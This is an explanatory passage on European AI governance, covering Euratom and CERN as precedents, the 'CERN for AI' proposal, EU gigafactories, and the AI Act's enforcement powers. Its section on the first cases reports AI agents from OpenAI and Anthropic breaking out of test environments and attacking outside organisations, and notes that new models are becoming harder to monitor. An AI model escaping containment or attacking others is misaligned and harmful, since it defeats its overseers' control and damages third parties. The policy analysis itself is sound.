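| Share intelligence | Analyse satellite images and the reports that governments choose to send | Spies, intercepted communications and the decision to share |
| Answer economic coercion | Restrict trade, services and investment by qualified majority | Most export licences |
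| Answer sabotage or attack | Impose sanctions if all members agree | Armed forces, including France's nuclear weapons |

The EU is strongest where it can treat a security problem as a matter of trade. Suppose a foreign government threatened to cut off Europe's supply of AI chips unless the EU dropped a safety rule. Under a regulation in force since December 2023, the Council could find by qualified majority that this was economic coercion, and the Commission could then retaliate, for example by barring that country's companies from public contracts. But if that government's hackers stole a model's weights from a laboratory in Helsinki, Finnish agencies would investigate, and a single member state could block EU sanctions.

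Trade powers are less effective against the United States, which supplies both the chips and much of Europe's defence. Europe's best reply would be to withhold ASML's chip-making machines, but that would depend on the Dutch government, which licenses their export. It would have to weigh the interests of one of the country's largest companies and its own reliance on American protection.

Shared intelligence is probably the weakest point. An authority that had to judge whether a rival was hiding a data centre would need secrets that governments are reluctant to show even to close allies, because a leak can expose the source. The EU's satellite centre in Spain could help look for large sites, but it could not tell what a company was training inside them.

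Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, raised some of these dangers in her annual speech in September 2026. *SOTEU 2026* (Müller, Buchanan Ponczek and colleagues, 2026) reports that she spoke of increasingly powerful hacking tools and of advanced systems falling into adversaries' hands. Her main answers were European computing capacity and talks with the leading AI companies. She rejected the idea that Europe must win the race to build the most advanced models. If Europe does not build them, it will have fewer model weights to guard, but it will still need intelligence about other countries' models and a defence against attacks that use them.

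An authority that only set safety rules for companies selling in Europe could work without an army, as EU regulators do in other industries. But the plan for a compute authority includes a strategy of declared threats, which would rely on French and British forces. Those forces answer to their own governments, and Britain is no longer in the EU.

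## Euratom, CERN and the plans for a shared European AI laboratory

In the 1950s European governments founded two joint ventures in nuclear science. CERN, set up near Geneva in 1954, became the world's leading laboratory for particle physics. Euratom's founders wanted it to build a common atomic industry, but it ended up mainly as an inspectorate. Europeans who want a shared AI laboratory usually name CERN as their model. In 2024, for example, Ursula von der Leyen promised a European AI research council that would pool resources as CERN does. But Euratom is the closer match for AI, because it dealt with a technology that both companies and armies wanted.

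### What Euratom owns and inspects

Jean Monnet turned to atomic energy after the French Assembly rejected the Defence Community. The industry was new, so few companies had interests to protect, and the Suez crisis of 1956 made governments anxious about their oil. The six members of the Coal and Steel Community signed the Euratom treaty in Rome in March 1957. Three experts appointed by the governments recommended that the six countries have 15 gigawatts of nuclear power by 1967.

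Article 86 of the Euratom treaty makes the Community the owner of special fissile material, which includes plutonium and enriched uranium but not natural uranium. A power company that buys enriched fuel still has an unlimited right to use it, provided it accepts inspections. The Community does not own material that a government has put to military use, so France owns the plutonium in its warheads.

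Euratom's Supply Agency is supposed to give all users equal access to fuel. It has first claim on ores and fissile material produced in the member states, and only it can conclude supply contracts. In practice, buyers and sellers agree on the terms themselves and the Agency signs. France bypassed the Agency on some contracts in the 1960s, arguing that the rules had lapsed, and the European Court of Justice ruled against France in 1971.

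Euratom's inspectors have stronger powers than those of the IAEA. They can enter civil nuclear sites at any time, read the records and question the staff. If a company breaks the rules, the European Commission, Euratom's executive since 1967, can withdraw the company's nuclear material. It can also put the company under an outside administrator, chosen jointly with the national government, for up to four months. In 1990 it placed a fuel factory in Lingen, West Germany, under administration after the factory mistakenly shipped enriched uranium to the United States. An AI agency with the same power could put an outside manager in charge of a data centre whose owner had concealed a training run.

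Euratom also had a research budget of $215 million for its first five years, and opened laboratories in Italy, Belgium, West Germany and the Netherlands. The Italian laboratory, at Ispra, developed its own reactor design, ORGEL.

### How national programmes overtook Euratom

France already had a large atomic agency, the CEA, which spent far more than Euratom did and was secretly preparing to build a bomb. French negotiators had made sure that the treaty did not forbid one, and France tested its first in February 1960. France also wanted the six member states to build a uranium enrichment plant together, but its partners preferred to buy cheap enriched uranium from the United States, so France built a plant alone.

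Charles de Gaulle, who returned to power five months after the treaty took effect, disliked supranational bodies and had no wish to share the CEA's work. When Étienne Hirsch, Euratom's president, defended the Community's independence too vigorously, de Gaulle refused to renew his term. The research programme also suffered because each government wanted Euratom to support its own preferred reactor and to spend as much in its country as it had paid in. By the late 1960s the governments could not agree on another five-year plan, and no company built a commercial power station to the ORGEL design.

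France was not the only reason Euratom fell short. Oil became cheap again after Suez, so nuclear power seemed less urgent, and the six member states missed the target of 15 gigawatts by a wide margin. West Germany also wanted its companies, rather than a public body, to lead the industry. When European governments decided to enrich uranium together in the 1970s, they did so outside Euratom, in two competing groups. Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands founded Urenco, and France led Eurodif.

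Euratom's inspections survived because they served every member. They reassured France's neighbours about each other's civil plants, helped the six obtain American fuel, and took no business away from national companies. Euratom's other lasting success is fusion research, which is still too far from commercial use for governments to fight over. That history poses a problem for the proposed compute authority, which would have to both inspect the industry and run its most valuable part.

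### How CERN works

CERN began with twelve members, including West Germany, neutral Sweden and communist Yugoslavia. Under its convention, it may do only fundamental research, shall have "no concern with work for military requirements" and must publish its results or make them generally available.

CERN's members pay in proportion to their net national income, averaged over several recent years. Germany has roughly a fifth of the members' combined income, so it pays about a fifth of the budget. Together, the members contribute around 1.2 billion Swiss francs a year. Each country has one vote in the Council, whatever it pays. Most decisions need only a simple majority, but choosing a Director-General requires two-thirds of the members, and admitting a new member requires all of them. The Council still tries to reach a consensus, since a large contributor that kept losing votes could leave.

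A few countries have left CERN. Yugoslavia withdrew in 1961 because of the cost, and Spain left in 1969 and rejoined in 1983. The most serious dispute was over a giant accelerator that CERN planned in the 1960s. Several countries offered sites for it, and in 1968 Britain refused to take part. John Adams, the British engineer in charge of the project, then proposed building the accelerator beside the existing laboratory. This cut the cost and ended the contest over the site. Britain joined the project, and the CERN Council approved it in 1971.

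Governments kept paying for CERN mainly because no European country could afford its accelerators alone, and physicists from every member state could use them. The formula for contributions also helped, because governments did not have to renegotiate their shares for each project. In the United States, by contrast, Congress funded the Superconducting Super Collider year by year, and cancelled it in 1993 after spending about $2 billion. CERN's Council approved the Large Hadron Collider the following year.

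CERN's subject was also easier to cooperate on than Euratom's. France funded both in the same years, but it kept its most valuable atomic work out of Euratom while cooperating willingly at CERN. French officials had little to lose at CERN, because discovering a new particle gave no country an advantage over its neighbours. Two cases cannot prove that the difference in subject was decisive, but a general French dislike of joint institutions does not easily explain the contrast.

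### The "CERN for AI" proposal

The most detailed plan for a European AI laboratory is *CERN for AI* (Juijn, Pataki and colleagues, 2024), from the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels. It sets out the laboratory's purpose and cost. The laboratory's main task would be to make general-purpose AI trustworthy, which the paper describes as an unsolved scientific problem. The laboratory is also intended to strengthen Europe's economy and security.

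They estimated that it would cost €31.5 billion over three years:

| Item | Cost | Basis of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | €13 billion | 200,000 Nvidia GB200 units at €65,000 each |
| Connections between chips | €5 billion | A markup on the price of the chips |
| Buildings, power and cooling | €6.5 billion | €14 million per megawatt |
| Staff | €4.5 billion | 3,000 people at an average of €500,000 a year |
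| Energy | €1.5 billion | €0.07 per kilowatt-hour |
| Other operations | €1 billion | Maintenance and administration |

The annual cost would be about eight times what member states contribute to CERN each year. The researchers would work at a single centre, and the chips would be housed on one to five campuses. Juijn and colleagues expected each government to ask for a share of the computers, and warned that spreading them across every member state would make training much less efficient.

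A second report, the Centre for Future Generations' *Building CERN for AI*, explains how to run the laboratory. It borrows from ARPA, the American defence research agency that created the forerunner of the internet. ARPA hires unusually able programme directors, gives each a difficult goal and a fixed term, and lets them spend money with little interference.

Suppose a scientist wanted to find out whether a model's written reasoning reflects how it reached an answer. She would have three months to refine her plan and defend it before the laboratory's leaders and independent experts. If they approved the plan, they would place it in a lower or higher security tier. In the lower tier she could usually hire teams at universities and companies across Europe, but sensitive work would stay in-house. The programme would end after five to seven years, and the laboratory would normally publish or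 license the results.

Under the Centre for Future Generations' plan, national representatives would sit on the laboratory's governing board and decide strategy, while companies could only advise. Britain, Switzerland and Canada would be founding members, along with the EU and its partners in the European Economic Area. Other countries could become partial members without access to the most sensitive work. The board could suspend or expel a member that passed technology to outsiders.

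Despite its name, the plan rejects CERN's legal form because a new treaty organisation would take too long to create. It recommends a Joint Undertaking, a type of public-private body that the EU can set up under Article 187 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. Euratom's treaty had already provided for such bodies, and its members used one to run a large fusion experiment in England. EuroHPC, the Joint Undertaking that runs Europe's shared supercomputers, was operating ten months after the Commission proposed it. But it has struggled to recruit, and EU auditors found that it had hired only 21 additional people, for a total of 36. The Centre for Future Generations partly blames restrictive hiring rules that EuroHPC chose for itself, and a laboratory of 3,000 people would need different rules from the start.

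### What the Commission has done

The Commission has not created this laboratory. It has started several smaller projects that each provide part of it.

In November 2025 the European Commission launched RAISE, the Resource for AI Science in Europe, which EURAXESS's *€100 Million AI in Science Pilot Projects Under Horizon Europe 2026–27* (2025) described as "a virtual institute envisioned as a 'CERN for AI'". The Commission's *Commission launches 'Resource for AI Science in Europe'* (2025) puts the pilot's budget at €107 million, about a third of one per cent of the think tank's estimate. Most of this goes out in grants, including €75 million for research networks and doctoral training. Science|Business' *EU's AI science plan gets mixed reception* also mentions a planned €30 million call for AI models in fields such as materials science. The Commission also promised €600 million to buy computing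 time for scientists.

RAISE therefore has no central laboratory and no large research staff. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, had urged the Commission to give it both, and to make it independent of the Commission, in its *Response to the call for evidence on a European strategy for AI*. At the end of August 2026 RAISE was still in its pilot phase and was recruiting an academic advisory board, according to ERA Portal Austria's *Call for experts for RAISE High-Level Academic Advisory Board is closing soon* (2026). The Commission plans to expand RAISE under the EU budget that begins in 2028.

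The computing time is meant to come from AI gigafactories, very large data centres that companies will build and run. On 30 July 2026 EuroHPC invited bids for up to seven. Four would have at least 75,000 advanced AI chips each and three at least 100,000 each (Open Future, *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories*, 2026), for a total of at least 600,000. *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’* (Stan, 2026) put the total cost at about €30 billion, with €10 billion from the EU and its member states and the rest from private investors.

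Most of the public money is still uncertain. According to Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU's AI Gigafactories* (2026), the EU has committed €1 billion, which participating states must at least match. Another €4 billion depends on the next EU budget. The governments promise to buy computing time once a site is running, rather than pay for construction, and the EU's share cannot exceed 17% of the cost of the computing equipment.

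The companies must find other customers for the remaining capacity, and the rules let them sign up American cloud providers. Open Future points out that the project is supposed to reduce those providers' dominance. Without them, though, some sites might never attract enough private money.

Bids for the AI gigafactories were originally due on 12 November. In October the Commission had received none and moved the deadline to 3 December (Economía Digital, *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA*, 2026). This means little by itself, because bidders often wait until the last days. In November EuroHPC postponed the deadline for one of the two lots again, to 4 February 2027, so that governments could complete their budget procedures and commit their money (EuroHPC JU, *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia*, 2026). CERN's formula spares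 its members this kind of delay. The original timetable already gave the sites until the second half of 2028 to open (EuroHPC JU, *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call*, 2026).

The Commission is also supporting a frontier model, with computing time instead of cash. In February 2026 it opened a competition called the Frontier AI Grand Challenge, which was won by EUROPA, a group led by the Italian company Domyn. According to the Commission's *Commission selects EUROPA consortium as the winner* (2026), the group will build an open model in all 24 official EU languages. The competition was for a model with more than 400 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. The prize is at most 2.5% of EuroHPC's computing capacity for one year, according to Granted AI, a website that lists grants. The number of parameters is a poor measure of quality, and a model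 of that size trained with so little compute is unlikely to match the best American ones.

Meanwhile SPRIND, the German government's innovation agency, is running a €125 million competition to create at least three frontier AI companies in Europe. The sum is small, but Germany is paying for a national programme alongside the common one, as France did with atomic energy.

### Commercial rivals

CERN competed with American laboratories for discoveries, but the two sides published their results and exchanged staff. No company could hire physicists away with huge pay packages to build a private collider. A European AI laboratory would have to recruit from companies that, according to Juijn and colleagues, were offering top researchers millions of dollars in shares in 2024. An average cost of €500,000 per employee is extremely generous for a public body, but it might still not be enough to attract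 the people the laboratory most needs.

The laboratory would also be heavily outspent on compute. At their 2026 rate, the largest American technology companies spend the equivalent of its entire three-year budget on computing clusters in about three weeks. Its 200,000 GB200 units would provide roughly a million H100 equivalents, slightly less than SpaceX's Colossus 2 alone. That many chips would have put the laboratory among the leaders when the plan appeared in 2024.

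The Centre for Future Generations argued in early 2025 that money might matter less than people thought, because the Chinese company DeepSeek had built a strong model with relatively few resources. In later advice to the Commission, the Centre was more cautious, noting that DeepSeek had still needed billion-dollar infrastructure to achieve that efficiency.

Daan Juijn, the lead author of the 2024 proposal and a co-author of the Europe 2031 scenario, has also become less hopeful. In Science|Business' *Europe 2031 scenario offers stark message about consequences of European inaction*, he says Europe should assume that it has by default lost the competition over today's large language models. He still supports funding new approaches that might overtake these models, but advises Europe not to rely entirely on such approaches.

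### Secrets

CERN's duty to publish kept its politics simple, since no member could suspect another of hiding results. The AI laboratory could follow that example only at first, because it would share less as its models became more capable. Under the plan, it would publish its early models for anyone to use. It would license models that were dangerous enough, for example because they could help somebody make a biological weapon, only to approved companies. It would run the most dangerous models itself and sell access to them.

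Secrecy would bring back the quarrels that weakened Euratom. The countries hosting the campuses would physically control the model weights, and each member would have to trust the others' security checks on staff. France might also hesitate to send its best researchers to a common laboratory if they would otherwise work for Mistral, the Paris company that makes Europe's best-known models. Under the plan, only trusted members would get full access, and those that leak would be expelled. Expulsion might work for a small country, but it would be harder to expel the host of the largest data centre.

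### A laboratory that doesn't have to win

Supporters can reply that such a laboratory could be useful without building the best models. Juijn and colleagues proposed that it run between three and ten research programmes on neglected approaches, such as working out what happens inside a model or designing systems that provably stay within set limits, rather than try to beat American companies at their own methods. They argued that private companies mostly copy one another. If the method the companies share fails on more capable AI, they may all fail together, so it would be valuable for somebody to have tried the alternatives.

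The best argument for the laboratory is that everyone could use its safety research. CERN let anyone use the World Wide Web free of charge, and the whole world benefited, although American companies made most of the money. Similarly, if European researchers found a reliable test for whether a model was deceiving its users, a laboratory in San Francisco could adopt it at once. That would make AI safer everywhere, but it would disappoint any government that had funded the European laboratory to catch up with American ones.

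The researchers would still need powerful models to study, because a method that works on a small model may fail on a large one. Buying or negotiating access to companies' models would be much cheaper than training equivalents, but the laboratory would then depend on firms that could withdraw their cooperation. It would therefore benefit from having some computing capacity of its own.

### The risk of adding a competitor

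People worried about an AI race may object that a European laboratory would add another competitor. The Centre for Future Generations wants a laboratory that could one day advance the capabilities of the world's most advanced systems. As it approached the frontier, American and Chinese developers might respond by testing their models less. Spies would also have another set of model weights to steal, and any pause in AI development would require one more party's agreement.

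At its planned size, the laboratory would probably put little pressure on the leading AI developers, and a board of governments might accept a pause more easily than a company with shareholders would. Some of the laboratory's research could make a pause easier to verify, since the plan includes security features built into chips that could show how their owners were using them. The more immediate danger is that the laboratory could speed up its rivals without catching them. Research that makes a model's reasoning more reliable also makes the model more capable, and if the laboratory published such work, the companies with the most chips would gain the most.

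The plan for the laboratory reserves at least 25% of spending on compute and staff for foundational research on making AI robust, reliable and transparent. The same share of the whole budget would be nearly €8 billion over three years, more than 70 times the budget of the RAISE pilot. Governments could fund this research first, through RAISE, and decide later whether to build frontier models too. They would get most of the safety benefit at a quarter of the price, and France and Germany would have less reason to protect their own companies from the laboratory.

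## How the European Union gained its powers, and what they let it do about AI

The European Union can make laws that bind any company selling in its market of about 450 million people, though it spends little on AI research and has no army. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine the developers of the most powerful AI models, including American ones, under the AI Act. This authority goes back to two court cases from the 1960s and a treaty change that governments made in 1986 to help companies sell across borders.

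### How European law came to bind people directly

In March 1957 the six members of the Coal and Steel Community signed the Treaty of Rome, which created the European Economic Community. They agreed to abolish tariffs between them and to run common policies on farming and foreign trade. A Commission would propose laws and a Council of national ministers would adopt them.

The treaty did not explain what a company could do if a government broke it. In 1960 a Dutch haulage firm, Van Gend en Loos, imported a chemical used in glue from West Germany and had to pay a tariff of 8%, up from 3%. The treaty banned members from raising tariffs on each other's goods, so the firm sued in a Dutch court. Under most treaties only another government could have complained. In February 1963 the European Court of Justice ruled for the company. The court's principle of direct effect lets people and companies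 rely on clear European rules in their own national courts.

The next case began when Flaminio Costa, a Milan lawyer, refused to pay an electricity bill of 1,925 lire because he thought Italy had broken the treaty by nationalising the power industry. Italy's constitutional court held that judges should apply the nationalisation law, since it was newer than the treaty. In July 1964 the European Court ruled that European law takes precedence even over later national laws, a principle called primacy.

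Direct effect and primacy make European law unusually hard for a government to evade. If a government ignores a rule, a business that loses money as a result can sue in a local court, and national judges and bailiffs will enforce the rule. But national courts have never accepted primacy without limits. In May 2020 Germany's constitutional court declared that the European Court of Justice had exceeded its powers when it approved a bond-buying programme.

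### The empty chair

Under the Treaty of Rome, ministers were to start deciding many more questions by majority vote in January 1966. In 1965, Walter Hallstein, the Commission's president, proposed giving the Community its own revenue from tariffs and farm levies, and the European Parliament more say over the budget. Charles de Gaulle disliked both the proposal and the coming votes. France began boycotting Council meetings that July.

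France came back after seven months. Its farmers wanted the common farm policy, and de Gaulle had failed to win the December 1965 presidential election in the first round. Under the settlement, the Luxembourg Compromise, ministers would look for a solution acceptable to everyone whenever a country's "very important interests" were at stake. France held that they would have to keep talking until they all agreed. The other five did not accept this, and the text only recorded the disagreement.

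For most of the next twenty years ministers seldom voted, so France had in effect won a veto that appeared in no treaty. A large member can evidently take back a power it has signed away if its partners need its participation enough. But the other members kept the rule allowing majority votes, and in 1982 they outvoted Britain on farm prices when it claimed the same veto.

### The single market and the euro

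By the early 1980s the members had abolished tariffs between them, but differing national standards still kept out many goods. Common standards required unanimous agreement, which could take many years. Ministers took 17 years to agree on when their countries should recognise each other's architects.

In 1985 the Commission, under its new president Jacques Delors, listed about 300 laws that would create a single market by the end of 1992. The Single European Act, a treaty signed in February 1986, let the Council pass most of them by qualified majority. Margaret Thatcher distrusted European institutions, but she supported the change because British banks and insurers stood to gain and, under unanimity, any protectionist government could have blocked the programme. Laws on taxes, the free movement of people and workers' rights still required unanimity. The clause that introduced majority voting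 is now Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, the main legal basis of the AI Act.

The Maastricht Treaty of 1992 led to the euro. France wanted a say over interest rates that Germany's central bank was in effect setting for its neighbours, and Germany insisted that the new central bank be as independent as its own. Since 1999 the European Central Bank has set interest rates for every country that uses the euro, now 21. National governments kept control of taxes and spending. The debt crisis that began in Greece showed the weakness of this division, and governments responded by creating a common rescue fund and, in 2014, by having the European Central Bank supervise the largest banks.

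### The referendums of 2005 and Brexit

In 2004 governments signed a Constitution for Europe, which would have replaced the existing treaties with one text and given the Union an official anthem and flag. On 29 May 2005, 55% of French voters rejected it, and 62% of Dutch voters did the same three days later.

Governments dropped the proposed constitution's name and symbols and put most of its content into the Lisbon Treaty, which took effect in December 2009. Only Ireland held a referendum. Irish voters rejected the treaty in 2008 and approved it a year later, after receiving assurances on matters such as neutrality and taxation. Lisbon extended majority voting and gave the Parliament an equal part in most lawmaking. It also added the procedure for leaving the EU, which Britain used after 52% of voters chose Brexit in 2016.

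No other country has followed Britain out. In 2020 the remaining 27 members agreed to borrow up to €750 billion together to fund their recovery from the pandemic, something most of them had ruled out during the euro crisis. They have not agreed to majority voting on taxation, and they still take most decisions on foreign policy and defence unanimously.

### How a majority vote works

To pass a law by qualified majority, the Council normally needs the votes of at least 15 of the 27 member states that together have at least 65% of the EU's population. A group of states with more than 35% of the population can block a law, but only if it includes at least four countries.

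That rule could have mattered for AI. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy opposed binding duties on developers of general-purpose models and proposed codes of conduct instead. By Eurostat's estimates for January 2025, Germany has 83.6 million people, France 68.6 million and Italy 58.9 million, out of 450.2 million in the EU. Suppose that the Council had voted on the duties with these populations:

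| Countries against | Countries for | Population of those for | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, France and Italy | 24 | 239.1 million (53%) | Passes, because three countries are too few to block it |
| Germany, France, Italy and Malta | 23 | 238.5 million (53%) | Fails |
| Spain, Poland, Romania and the Netherlands | 23 | 327.6 million (73%) | Passes |
| The 13 smallest countries | 14 | 406.9 million (90%) | Fails, because 15 countries must vote for it |

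Malta has fewer than 600,000 people, but its vote would have decided the matter. An abstention would have had the same effect as a vote against.

The Council never held such a vote. Negotiators limited the heaviest duties to the most powerful models, and all 27 governments approved the AI Act in May 2024. Ministers usually bargain until nearly everyone agrees, but a government can ask for more if it is likely to find enough allies for a blocking minority.

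### Three explanations, and what they predict for AI

In *The Uniting of Europe* (1958), Ernst Haas expected integration to spread through "spillover". Once governments run one field in common, they face problems they can solve only by sharing another, and companies and unions start to take their demands to the new central institutions. This fits the path from the single market to the euro and then to common bank supervision well, but it doesn't fit de Gaulle's boycott. Haas later admitted that he had underestimated what a nationalist leader could do.

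If Haas is right, the AI Act should lead to further powers for the EU. Officials who must judge whether a model is dangerous would need secure computers to test it on, then warnings from intelligence services about stolen models, and eventually some way to respond to attacks. European governments would transfer these powers to the EU one at a time, because the existing rules could not work without them.

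In *The Choice for Europe* (1998), Andrew Moravcsik studied five major bargains between 1955 and 1991 and concluded that governments were in control throughout. They pursued mainly the economic interests of their own producers, the largest states had the most influence, and they gave powers to common institutions to make sure everyone kept the bargain. Thatcher's support for the Single European Act fits this account well. Direct effect is harder for it to explain, because no government bargained for it. Moravcsik can reply that governments could have reversed the Court's rulings by amending the treaty, but an amendment needs unanimity, so the survival of the rulings does not prove that most governments liked them.

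Moravcsik's account implies that the EU will get new powers over AI only where its most influential governments expect to gain. France would protect Mistral, and Germany would protect the manufacturers that want to use AI in their machines. An AI accident would do little to expand the EU's powers unless it changed what those governments wanted.

Liesbet Hooghe and Gary Marks added public opinion to the explanation of integration in *A Postfunctionalist Theory of European Integration* (2009). They argue that until about 1990 most voters paid little attention to Europe and left it to their leaders. Since then, parties have been able to win votes by presenting integration as a threat to national identity, so governments avoid agreements that might need approval in a referendum. The referendums of 2005 and 2016 support this argument, although the Lisbon Treaty and the borrowing of 2020 suggest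 that leaders can often bypass voters.

By this reasoning, safety rules for AI models should pass easily, since few people feel that a product standard threatens their nation. A European authority with its own intelligence service or troops would be much harder to create. Fear of AI could weaken resistance to such an authority, but the theory offers no way to estimate by how much.

The evidence from the AI Act so far fits Moravcsik's theory best, because governments kept control of the fields they cared about most. It is a weak test of Haas's theory, because the process he described took decades in other fields and the Commission has had its powers over AI models for only four months.

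### What the AI Act requires

The Act is a regulation, so it applies in every member state without needing a national law to carry it out. Its drafters based it mainly on Article 114, arguing that 27 different sets of national rules would break up the market for AI.

A law under Article 114 may protect health and safety, but it must also genuinely improve the working of the market. In 2000 the European Court struck down an EU ban on tobacco advertising because much of it, such as the ban on advertisements on ashtrays and parasols in cafés, did nothing to help trade. Safety rules for a model sold in both Paris and Warsaw easily pass this test, but a rule for a model that is never released would be harder to defend.

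Much of the Act regulates particular uses of AI. The European Commission's public summary, *AI Act*, lists nine banned practices, including social scoring and reading employees' emotions at work. Developers of systems for high-risk uses, such as sorting job applications and scoring people for loans, must meet stricter standards.

The rules on general-purpose models matter more for frontier AI. Developers must document how they built a model and tell companies that build products on it what it can and cannot do, though some open models are exempt from these duties. Developers must also have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training material, as OPI, Greece's copyright organisation, notes.

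Article 55 places further duties on developers of models with "systemic risk". They must test the models, including by trying to make them misbehave, and must assess and reduce risks on a European scale. They must also report serious incidents and protect the models and data centres against theft and attack. The Act presumes a model is in this class if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations. OpenAI's GPT-4 probably passed that mark in 2023. A cluster of 10,000 H100 chips would reach it in about four weeks.

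Better training methods make any fixed threshold outdated, so the Commission can change this one or place a smaller model in the class based on its abilities or number of users.

To show that they comply, companies can follow a code of practice that independent experts wrote in 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed it. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

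### The AI Office and its powers

The AI Office, a department of the Commission, supervises general-purpose models directly, while national authorities handle most other AI systems. The duties on these models began in August 2025, but as Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, explains, the Commission could not investigate or fine anyone until 2 August 2026. Four articles contain its main powers:

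| Article | Power | What it could mean for a laboratory whose AI system escaped during a test |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Request documents and information | The company must hand over its records of the escape |
| 92 | Evaluate the model | The Office's experts test whether the model escapes again |
| 93 | Order changes, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model | The company must improve its safeguards or stop offering the model in the EU |
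| 101 | Impose fines | A company with a turnover of €20 billion pays up to €600 million |

The largest fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The €15 million figure matters only for companies with a turnover below €500 million. The powers apply wherever the developer has its headquarters, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026), and a company can be fined just for refusing to supply information. These fines are small compared with those of the High Authority, which could usually fine a steel cartel's members twice their turnover in the products concerned. A large AI company could treat 3% as a cost of doing business, so an order to withdraw a model is the more serious threat.

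The Office may not have enough people to use all these powers. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which found the Office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The Office has sought outside help. It has opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers and appointed a lead scientific adviser, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

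### What governments kept out, and what they postponed

Governments excluded from the AI Act any AI used solely for military, defence or national security purposes. Csernatoni (2025), in *The EU's AI Power Play*, attributes this exclusion mainly to a group of member states led by France, and warns that it lets governments use AI for mass surveillance at protests and borders. The exclusion also means that the AI Office would have no right to inspect a model that a member state's defence ministry trained and used only for military purposes, even if it were more dangerous than any commercial model. If the ministry's contractor also sold the model to banks, the Act would apply to the commercial version.

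Research and testing before a product reaches the market are exempt as well, which has turned out to matter sooner.

In 2026 the EU passed a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus, which delayed the rules for high-risk AI systems that were due to start that August. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), the rules will now start on 2 December 2027 for most of these systems and on 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products, such as medical devices. The package also banned AI tools that make sexual images of people without their consent, starting on 2 December 2026.

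Supporters of the delay argued that the technical standards were not ready, and many national regulators were not ready either. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight member states had told the Commission whom to contact about enforcement, Gao Ya reported for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. In May 2025, months before the Commission proposed the delay, Csernatoni had criticised the EU's wider retreat from regulation for addressing the wrong problem. In her view, European AI companies suffer more from a lack of capital, a fragmented market and reliance on foreign cloud providers than from EU rules.

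The Omnibus did not postpone the Commission's powers over general-purpose models. This makes political sense because the companies with the heaviest duties for those models are mostly American, while delaying the rules for high-risk systems helps thousands of European firms.

### The first cases

The first cases began with two incidents in the summer of 2026 involving AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Anthropic reported that its Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations.

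Brando Benifei, who had led the Parliament's work on the Act, complained that the EU had learned about the Hugging Face attack from a company blog post. But the news site Euractiv had reported that OpenAI notified the EU under the Act. Both accounts could be true if the notification came after the post.

On 24 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, with extra questions for the developers of systemic-risk models. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) reported that dozens of companies received them. Euractiv's *EXCLUSIF : L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* lists cybersecurity, safety and copyright among the subjects. In September Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told the companies to "get their house in order". He added that the Commission could recall models in extreme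 cases, according to Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026).

OpenAI and Anthropic then handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient and demanded more (Constantin 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). By November the Commission was asking how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

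*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites Bloomberg's sources as saying that formal investigations of both companies could open in December or January. The Commission confirmed only that it was studying their replies. By early December it had not fined a frontier developer or ordered one to withdraw a model.

Any fine would probably end in court, because both incidents happened during tests and some lawyers argue that the research exemption therefore covers them. The Commission could answer that a company selling systemic-risk models in Europe must also manage the risks they create during development, and that the exemption does not cover a test that ends in an attack on someone else's computers. Bloomberg's sources expect an argument of this kind. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, considers the existing rules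 adequate for rogue agents, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026).

If the exemption covers the tests, the EU can regulate models that companies sell but can do little before release, when a developer knows least about what a new model will do. Governments could amend the Act to cover the tests, but they would have to persuade the Court that a rule for laboratories still served the single market.

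Several civil society groups and researchers such as Stuart Russell have urged EU leaders to enforce the Act in full. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, they point out that the strictest duties depend on what companies declare about themselves, and they want the EU to be able to check claims about compute and test results independently. This seems the most useful of their requests, because even a generous reading of the law would not help an office that had to take a company's word for what happened.

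### Whether market access gives the EU influence abroad

The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" for the spread of EU rules beyond Europe. Companies sometimes apply a European rule everywhere because making separate versions of a product would cost too much. Apple, for example, now sells iPhones worldwide with the charging port that EU law requires. Foreign governments also sometimes copy EU rules. Both effects depend on the EU market being too valuable to leave, and companies' worldwide use of a rule also depends on the product being expensive to vary by region.

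Companies can vary some parts of an AI model by region more easily than others. They can quickly switch off a feature for European users. Apple kept its AI features off iPhones in the EU for months, and in 2024 Meta withheld some of its Llama models from Europe, citing unpredictable regulation. But a developer normally trains one model for the whole world. If it satisfies the AI Office by testing that model for dangerous abilities or guarding the weights against theft, users in Brazil and Japan benefit too. The EU is therefore likely to have more influence abroad over testing and security than over what a model may say to its users.

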